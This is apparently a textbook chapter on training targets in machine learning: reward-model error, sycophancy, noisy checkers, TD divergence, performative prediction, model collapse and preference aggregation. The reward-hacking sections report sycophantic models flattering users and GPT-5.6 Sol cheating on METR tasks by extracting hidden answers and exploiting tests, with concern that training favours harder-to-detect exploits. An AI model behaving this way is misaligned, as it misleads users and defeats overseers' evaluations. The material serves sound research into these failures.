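A reward model can have a very small average error and still rate a terrible policy highest. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many forms, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space. If that form makes up 0.01 percent of the reward model's training data, the model can give it the highest possible reward with almost no increase in average error. A policy that maximises this reward will give harmful answers to dangerous requests, with cat emojis between the words.

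The general result applies whenever a bad policy's actions together have a probability below ε in the reward model's training data. A learned reward can then match the true reward except on those actions, where it is higher. If the increase is no larger than the reward's range, the average error stays below ε as a share of that range, but the bad policy can become optimal under the learned reward. This can still happen with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, though the bad actions then have to be even rarer.

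Better data may not be enough either. Suppose the tolerated error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no actions in common. Their probabilities in the training data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of ε or less. If ε is 1 percent, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would make every possible training distribution unsafe.

If the training data cover every action, a small enough average error in the reward model does guarantee a good policy. But the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest action, which is extremely small for a language model. Fluri and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. They prove that a dangerous reward model with low error exists, but leave open how likely training is to produce it.

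### How raters' approval becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can begin with a small bias in the raters. In the previous section, a bonus for confidence led raters to prefer the worse response 55 percent of the time. If the same bonus is instead for agreeing with the user, a reward model that fits the raters' choices gives the agreeable response a reward 0.2 higher than the honest one.

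Training on this reward makes the bias much larger. If the objective is the expected reward minus τ times the divergence from the initial policy π<sub>0</sub>, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

With τ = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. A policy that initially chose between the two responses at random would agree 98 percent of the time. Without any penalty, it would eventually agree every time. A model trained with cross-entropy to imitate the raters' choices would agree 55 percent of the time.

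Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that human raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

The best-known failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging rash decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the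 results of standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The update changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the new reward contributed to the failure.

The trial with users would have been a poor safeguard in any case, because it measured the same approval that the new reward did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained a model on their ratings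 would reinforce its sycophancy.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward don't make the policy worse. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) start from the formula for the push on a logit, π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*). If a bad output receives the wrong reward but that reward is below the average, *V*, the push is still downward, so the error usually does no harm. Errors on very improbable outputs also hardly matter, because the push is proportional to π(*y*).

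Some errors in the reward even speed up training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy begins with a probability of 0.001 for the best output and 0.1 for the mediocre one, the average reward is about −0.82. The push on the mediocre output is then 0.1 × 1.62, roughly 90 times the push on the best one. The policy moves almost entirely to the mediocre output, then stalls because nearly every sample has the same reward. If the mediocre output's reward is wrongly set at −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

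The same researchers saw a similar effect in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier for the initial model, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward scheme worked. Partial credit therefore does not reliably fix groups in which every answer fails.

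An error on an improbable output may go undiscovered in a short training run and still be exploited in a much longer one. The claim that such errors are harmless is therefore compatible with the example of the cat emojis. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed training time, and the initial probability it requires shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Fluri and colleagues consider a policy that has fully maximised the learned reward, however improbable its behaviour was at first.

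The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy, but the idea has some practical use. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly. Shang and colleagues devised a version of this measure that ignores rankings unlikely to do harm. It was usually better than the standard measure at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

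### What automatic checks fix

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Because no human rates the answers, flattery earns no reward, and rewards are easier to produce. But the program checks only the final answer or the test results, so it can reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, or code that passes every test but fails on other inputs. Giving lucky guesses full marks also encourages guessing, as with the right-or-wrong grading described earlier.

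Checkers make mistakes as well. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 226,000 responses rejected by mathematics checkers found that 38.5 percent were correct. Most of these correct responses used an unexpected format or notation. Programming tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

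If the mistakes are random, training usually still goes in the right direction. Let ρ<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ<sub>−</sub> the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then has an expected reward higher than a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

The baseline removes the rest, so random mistakes shrink the signal to *J* times its original size, just as random label flips shrank the target earlier. With 40 percent of rewards flipped, *J* is 0.2. In one experiment in the survey, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent without flips. But a Llama model collapsed with 30 percent flipped, which the formula does not predict.

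In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic mistakes. They added errors to an exact checker and used it to train two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
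| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final accuracy was 85.6 percent when it was trained with the exact checker, 64.3 percent when it was rewarded for using the word "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was rewarded for using "python". "Certainly" is a harmless opening to a normal solution. Once every answer contained it, all the rewards were the same and learning stopped. The word "python" came with a habit of writing out a program and then making up its output, so rewarding the word reinforced the habit.

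The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes than before, but the models ended up worse. Accepting near misses on only one side teaches the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting them on both sides favours neither error.

A policy can also learn to evade a checker that is too strict. The Qwen model learned to avoid the penalty on English by answering in Chinese, and the OLMo model avoided it by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. In both cases the reward again depended on the arithmetic, so learning could resume.

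Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off too low. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

Similar failures happen without deliberate sabotage. When another language model is the checker, it approves some openings that sound like reasoning even if no answer follows. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. The evidence for this is narrow, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

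### Random rewards that raise scores

Some results seem to show that the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

A random reward *r* is independent of the answer *y*, so with a baseline *b*, the expected policy gradient is the average of *r* − *b* times the average of ∇log π(*y*). The second average is always zero, so the expected gradient is zero too. Any improvement must therefore come from another part of the training procedure, or from chance.

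Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise that far, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit on increases holds back rare tokens but not common ones, which favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code that it cannot run, and random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65 to over 90 percent. According to the summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference, these models do better on mathematics when they write this way. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

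Later studies dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's training data. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The study also found that the usual chat format lowers the base model's score, so part of the improvement may be a recovery of that loss. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers.

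Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probability. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues stress that the result depends on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues more broadly, based partly on experiments with OLMo, that some random updates will reinforce useful behaviour if the starting model can already do the task to some extent.

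In each of these explanations, the improvement comes from the starting model. Random rewards cannot correct a mistake that the model always makes. A higher score after training also does not prove that the reward was informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a random-reward run for comparison, testing more than one model family, and using problems published after the model's training data were collected.

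### Scoring a model that cheats

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a trained model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. On its standard set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any previous public model. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

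| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The prompts and task wording may affect how often the model cheats, and the test did not examine whether rewards in training had caused the behaviour. But a training process that scored the same attempts as successes would reinforce them, and a model that learns to cheat in training may misbehave elsewhere, as the experiments at Anthropic showed.

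Penalties correct only the cheating that someone detects. If exploits earn reward only when they go undetected, training favours the ones that are harder to notice. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train on GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, because this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since a future model with fewer visible problems might only be better at evading detection.

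## Targets that move as the model learns

In the delivery example, parcels take 40 minutes on rainy days whatever the model predicts, so the target stays fixed during training. In other settings, the target depends on the model. A model may learn from its own later predictions, its forecasts may change what people do, or its output may become training data for the next model.

### Fixed points

*T*(*f*) is the target when the model's current prediction is *f*. A stable target is a fixed point, a prediction for which *T*(*f*) = *f*. If training reaches that prediction, the error signal is still computed with it as the target.

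Whether training gets there depends on how far the target moves when the prediction moves by one unit. Call this number *s*, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant. A step of size η changes the prediction by η(*T*(*f*) − *f*), so

$$\text{new distance from the fixed point} = \left(1 - \eta(1 - s)\right) \times \text{old distance}.$$

For an ordinary target, *s* is 0 and each step shrinks the distance by a fraction η. If *s* is exactly 1, the distance never changes. If *s* is greater than 1, the target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it, whatever the step size. If *s* is less than −1, retraining all the way to the current target (η = 1) overshoots by more each time, but small enough steps still converge.

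### Learning from later predictions

Suppose a model predicts that a van leaving the depot will deliver its parcel in 40 minutes. Ten minutes later the van reaches a bridge, where the model predicts another 35 minutes. The total is now 45 minutes, so the company can raise the depot prediction towards 45 before the parcel arrives.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning applies this idea to rewards. The value *V*(*s*) of a state *s* is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward *k* steps later multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. After a move from state *s* to state *s*′ with reward *r*, the update is

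$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right) \nabla V(s),$$

where α is the learning rate. This is again a residual times a sensitivity, but the "outcome" *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) contains one of the model's own estimates. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It allows learning from every step without waiting for the end, and often speeds learning up.

The temporal difference (TD) update treats *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) as a fixed label, although changing θ also changes *V*(*s*′). *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes TD as minimising a new squared loss at every step, with the target reset to the current model's estimate.

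In general, no single fixed loss has the TD update as its gradient. Suppose state *A* always leads to state *B*, after which the episode ends, and each state has its own adjustable value. The average pushes on the two values are

$$r_A + \gamma V_B - V_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_B - V_B.$$

If both pushes were slopes of one smooth loss, the effect of $V_B$ on the first would equal the effect of $V_A$ on the second, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But the first effect is γ and the second is zero, so no such loss exists. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses the same symmetry test for models that are linear in their parameters. Reversible processes, which look the same run forwards or backwards, are an exception. According to *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020), their average update is a true gradient.

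Training can converge without a fixed loss. Here $V_B$ settles at $r_B$, and $V_A$ then settles at $r_A + \gamma r_B$, which are the correct values. But such training lacks gradient descent's guarantee that every small enough step lowers the same loss.

### Two states whose values diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) analyses the simplest failure, an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Two states share one parameter *w*, and their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and *w* = 0 represents them perfectly.

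Take a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and update only the first state. Then

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

If *w* starts at 10, the first state's value is 10 and its target is 18. The update raises *w* to 10.8, but this also raises the second state's value, which moves the target to 19.44. The residual has grown from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, the error is about 2,200 times its original size. The target moves by 1.8 for every unit *w* moves, so *s* is 1.8. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it.

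With a single parameter, this update is gradient descent on the function −0.4*w*², which has no minimum, so *w* moves ever further from zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a repelling equilibrium in a similar two-state example.

Updating the second state as well can stop the divergence. Suppose the second state leads back to itself 19 times out of 20 and otherwise ends the episode. Each update to it then multiplies *w* by 0.942. An agent that learns from whole episodes updates the second state 20 times on average for each update to the first, and together these 21 updates multiply *w* by about 0.33. But if the training data contain the two states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies *w* by 1.017, and the values still diverge.

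Sutton and Barto named the dangerous combination the deadly triad: parameters shared between states, bootstrapping, and off-policy data. Off-policy data come from a different way of acting than the one whose value the model is learning. Q-learning, a common method for learning the value of each action, normally has all three elements. The GRPO method described earlier avoids this problem because it scores complete answers and doesn't bootstrap. However, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that two of the three may already cause instability, so removing one isn't always enough.

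Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for divergence in practice by training variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. No true value could exceed 100, because rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99. Plain Q-learning produced estimates above 100 in 61 percent of runs. Many estimates rose past a million, but they typically came back below 100, and none became infinite. Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually played worse.

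Plain Q-learning gave unrealistic values in 94 percent of runs when it used one real reward before bootstrapping from its own estimate, compared with 21 percent when it used ten. Larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, but they still played better.

### Target networks and their replacements

A target network is an older copy of the model, used to compute the estimates in the target. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes two ways to update it. The program can replace it with a copy of the current model at intervals, as in the original deep Q-network (DQN), or move it slightly towards the current model at every step.

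In the two-state example, freezing the target for 100 steps lets *w* settle at 1.8 times its starting value before the next copy. The error grows 1.8-fold every 100 steps instead of 2,200-fold, but it still grows without limit. In the Atari experiments, the methods that bootstrapped from a target network were the most stable of those tested. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that target networks reduce the instability but do not eliminate it.

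Target networks also slow learning, since their estimates are always somewhat out of date. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the older copy of the model but prioritizes updates where the copy's estimates agree with the current model's.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) does without a target network. It proves that TD learning can converge, even with off-policy data, if training penalises large weights and the network includes LayerNorm, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size. Their condition for stability is that the average update always moves the parameters closer to a fixed point. The proof also requires bounded parameters and a learning rate that falls over time.

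The PQN algorithm learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel, without the large store of past experience that DQN needs. It converged on Baird's counterexample, a standard small problem on which ordinary off-policy TD learning diverges. On Atari, it was competitive with more complicated methods and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN. These results weaken the case that deep Q-learning needs a target network, but they don't show that training is stable for every combination of network and data.

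Gallici and colleagues point out that even when TD learning converges to a fixed point, the model's values can still differ from the true ones. The average update is zero there, but each error is measured against a target computed partly from the model's own estimates.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also move its target by changing what people do. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when the forecaster keeps retraining on the results.

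Suppose the delivery company publishes a forecast of θ minutes, and couriers hurry less when customers expect a longer wait. The average delivery then takes

$$10 + c\,\theta$$

minutes, where *c* is the strength of the effect. Under squared loss, each retraining sets the new forecast to the average outcome under the old one. Starting from 30 minutes, this gives the following forecasts.

| Retraining | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1.5 |
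|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 55 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 21.25 | 148.75 |
| 10 | 20.01 | 2,863 |

With *c* = 0.5, the forecast settles at 20 minutes, which is then the average delivery time. With *c* = 1.5, every forecast is too short, and each retraining makes the shortfall 50 percent larger. The only fixed point is −20 minutes, which is impossible, and training would move away from it anyway. Smaller steps don't help, because *s* is greater than 1.

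Smaller steps do help when raising the forecast lowers the outcome. Suppose drivers avoid a road with a long predicted delay, so that a forecast of θ minutes leads to an actual delay of 50 − 1.5θ minutes. The fixed point is 20. Full retraining from 22 gives 17, then 24.5, then 13.25, and the swings keep growing. With a step size of 0.2, the forecast goes from 22 to 21 to 20.5 and converges to 20.

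Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for full retraining. Let ε be the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit change in the parameters, *m* the smallest curvature of the loss, and β the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the parameters. Retraining two different models then multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/*m*. If

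$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single fixed point. For squared loss *m* and β are equal, and in the delivery example ε is the size of *c*, so the condition is that *c* lies between −1 and 1. Without any one of the assumptions about curvature, smoothness or sensitivity, they can construct a case in which retraining never settles.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

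Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. Write *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when the model with parameters θ is in use. The stable model $\theta_S$ and the performatively optimal model $\theta_O$ satisfy

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\left[\ell(z; \theta)\right], \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z; \theta)\right].$$

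The stable model is the best response to data it has already shaped. Finding the optimal model also requires accounting for how each candidate model would change the data.

The two can differ even in a simple forecast. Suppose a streaming site forecasts the probability that a viewer will finish a film, and promotes films with high forecasts, which makes people more likely to finish them. For the half of the films that suit the viewer, the site forecasts ½ + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the other half, it forecasts ½ − θ and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ. This is the main example in *Performative Prediction* with numbers filled in.

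| | Forecast for suitable films | Share finished | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the probability by nearly seven points. It still has a lower loss than the stable model, because its more extreme forecasts make viewers' behaviour easier to predict. A developer who fully minimised this loss would introduce a systematic error on purpose. Ordinary retraining stops at the stable model, which is calibrated.

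Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is suitably curved. But the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that in general neither property implies the other, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be the worst one available.

Suppose a firm chooses an advertising level θ between 0 and 1. Advertising costs ½θ² and brings in θ times the demand *z*, and demand is itself 0.75θ. The profit is then 0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 1. A firm that retrains on last month's demand treats *z* as fixed, so its best choice is θ = *z*, or three quarters of last month's level. The convergence condition holds throughout, and the firm cuts its advertising each month toward zero, where profit is lowest.

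### An event that no forecast gets right

Some outcomes have no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that happens exactly when its forecast probability is below ½. A traffic jam could behave this way if a forecast of ½ or more always persuaded enough drivers to stay at home. Full retraining would then alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 for ever, because a forecast of 1 is followed by a clear road and a forecast of 0 by a jam. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is exactly ½, which is still off by ½ every time.

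With small gradient steps, the forecast hovers around ½ and the jam happens on about half of the days, so the average residual is close to zero and the forecasts look calibrated. But anyone who sees whether the forecast is just above or just below ½ can tell whether there will be a jam. An auditor function that selects the forecasts below ½ gives an average residual of about +0.5. The smooth calibration error stays close to zero because it limits how sharply the weights can change with the forecast.

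The failure depends on the sudden jump at one half. If the probability of a jam fell continuously as the forecast rose, some forecast would equal the probability that it produced. But according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), sudden jumps are common in practice and make it harder to prove that training becomes stable.

### Training on model-written data

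A model's output can also become training data for later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on such output causes irreversible defects. In this process, called model collapse, rare kinds of content disappear first and the output becomes less varied.

If a model is trained with a proper loss on only its predecessor's output, its target is the predecessor's distribution. If the predecessor gives a certain answer 3 percent too often, the target includes the full error. In the terms used above, *s* is 1, so nothing pulls later models back towards the original data.

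Each generation also adds its own errors. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a thousand, and each model trains on 1,000 passages written by the previous one. The probability that none of the passages contains the fact is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. A model that only copies the frequencies in its data would then never produce the fact, and neither would its successors, so a random error in one sample would become a systematic error in all later models.

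*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations: limited samples, limits on what the model can represent, and imperfect learning. These correspond roughly to the estimation, approximation and optimisation errors described earlier. According to the review, collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

### Keeping the original data

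Developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding each generation's synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing the original data.

The arithmetic is easy to follow when the "model" is just an estimate of an average delivery time. The first estimate comes from *n* real records with variance σ², so its error has a variance of σ²/*n*. Each estimate then generates *n* new records, scattered around it with the same variance. If the new records replace the old ones, every generation adds another σ²/*n* to the error. If they are added to the old ones, the *t*-th batch makes up only 1/*t* of the data, so it adds only σ²/(*nt*²). The total then stays below

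$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

| Training data | Error variance at generation 100 (first generation = 1) |
|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 100 |
| Latest batch, 10% real and 90% synthetic | 5.3 |
| Original data plus every synthetic batch | 1.6 |
| The same number of records, all real | 0.01 |

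Accumulating data stops the error from growing much but does not remove the error in the first estimate. Fresh real data reduce that error. With 10 percent real records in every batch, *s* falls from 1 to 0.9, so old errors fade while new ones enter.

Richer models are less predictable than an average. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on a mix of fresh and synthetic data in each round. With 10 percent fresh data, the distribution of the models' output kept spreading as errors accumulated. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also states that replacing and accumulating data can have sharply different results, but cites a 2025 proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

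Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "collapse". *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses it for a drop in performance on held-out data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it when a model does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. Accumulation in the table counts as collapse by the second definition because its error variance is more than 160 times that of an equally large set of real records, even though it looks almost harmless compared with the first generation's error.

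According to *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, existing remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the data, or has correct labels. A company that collects text from the web may meet none of these conditions and so be unable to apply the remedies.

Developers who generate their own data are in a better position. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, a model writes new questions aimed at its current weaknesses, and a strong, verified labeller answers them. Each round fine-tunes the original base model on all the verified data so far, so errors in one model's parameters don't pass directly to the next. The verified answers add information from outside the loop, which a majority vote among the model's own answers cannot do.

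## Questions on which no agreed answer exists

Verified answers from outside a training loop can keep it from drifting into error, but for some questions nobody has such answers, or people disagree about what they are. Researchers often say these questions have "no ground truth", a phrase that covers four different situations.

| Situation | Example | What training could still track |
|---|---|---|
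| An answer exists, but nobody can check it | Whether a very large program contains a hidden security flaw | Checks on parts of the program, and similar cases with known answers |
| The answer will be known only later | Whether a new bridge will need major repairs within 20 years | The outcome when it arrives, and early signs such as cracks |
| The answer depends on whom one asks | Whether a chatbot for college applicants should bring up grants for poor students | Each group's preferences, if the records show who belongs to which group |
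| People dispute whether any answer is correct | Whether it is wrong to eat animals | What people judge, and how their judgements change with information |

The records can look the same in all four cases. Suppose 60 percent of raters say yes and 40 percent say no. If the question is about the security flaw, one group is wrong, but if it is about which reply people like, nobody is wrong and the model should learn the split. Cross-entropy training pushes the model toward a probability of 0.6 for yes in every case, so the developer has to decide what the split means.

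The bridge needs no new method, because a proper loss can score the forecast once the outcome is known. The other situations are harder.

### A preference cycle

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

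The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score *r*. Training stops changing the score of A when

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \sigma(r_A - r_C)\right) = 0.$$

Equal scores satisfy this condition, since the two brackets are then +1/6 and −1/6. The same holds for B and C. The loss is convex, so the only other solutions add the same constant to every score.

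The fitted model therefore predicts 50 percent for every pair, while the true figure is 67 percent in one direction. This is a systematic error that no scores can remove. Around the loop, the score differences always cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

To match the data, each difference would have to be log 2, and the three would add up to about 2.08.

A model that takes both responses as input can learn that 67 percent of people prefer one to the other, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.637. But correct predictions don't settle which response a chatbot should give. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that any rule that picks a single response must go against one of the majority preferences in the cycle. Whichever response it picks, two thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

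### How pooled preferences add up

A single score can also give a contestable ranking when there is no cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data pooled across hidden contexts ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give every response any score.

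This follows from the same stationarity condition. At the optimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A.

| Comparison | Share of users | Bradley–Terry prediction |
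|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. A chatbot trained on these scores would favour B, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. Either choice is defensible, because A is most people's favourite but the last choice of 40 percent, while B is nobody's last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the option that wins every head-to-head vote among the known weaknesses of Borda counting.

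The outcome also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without C, A would win with 60 percent, even though nobody ranks C above B. Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 0.4 and A would win.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the well-off users are 80 percent of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the other 20 percent gains 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average would be a loss of 0.4. Users would make the same choices in both cases,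 so the comparisons can't show whether mentioning the grant is better on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using the Anthropic-HH dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used reward models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful response higher in 52 percent of pairs, one trained on the harmlessness ratings did so in 4 percent, and one trained on both did so in 25 percent.

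Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the figure from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two points. Ranking by the same model's ordinary score raised the figure to 32 percent, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

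A simpler solution, where possible, is to make the hidden context an input. The delivery company could do this by restoring its weather column. A chatbot given applicants' incomes can mention the grant only to those who may qualify. Adding the context doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone.

### Policies that mix their answers

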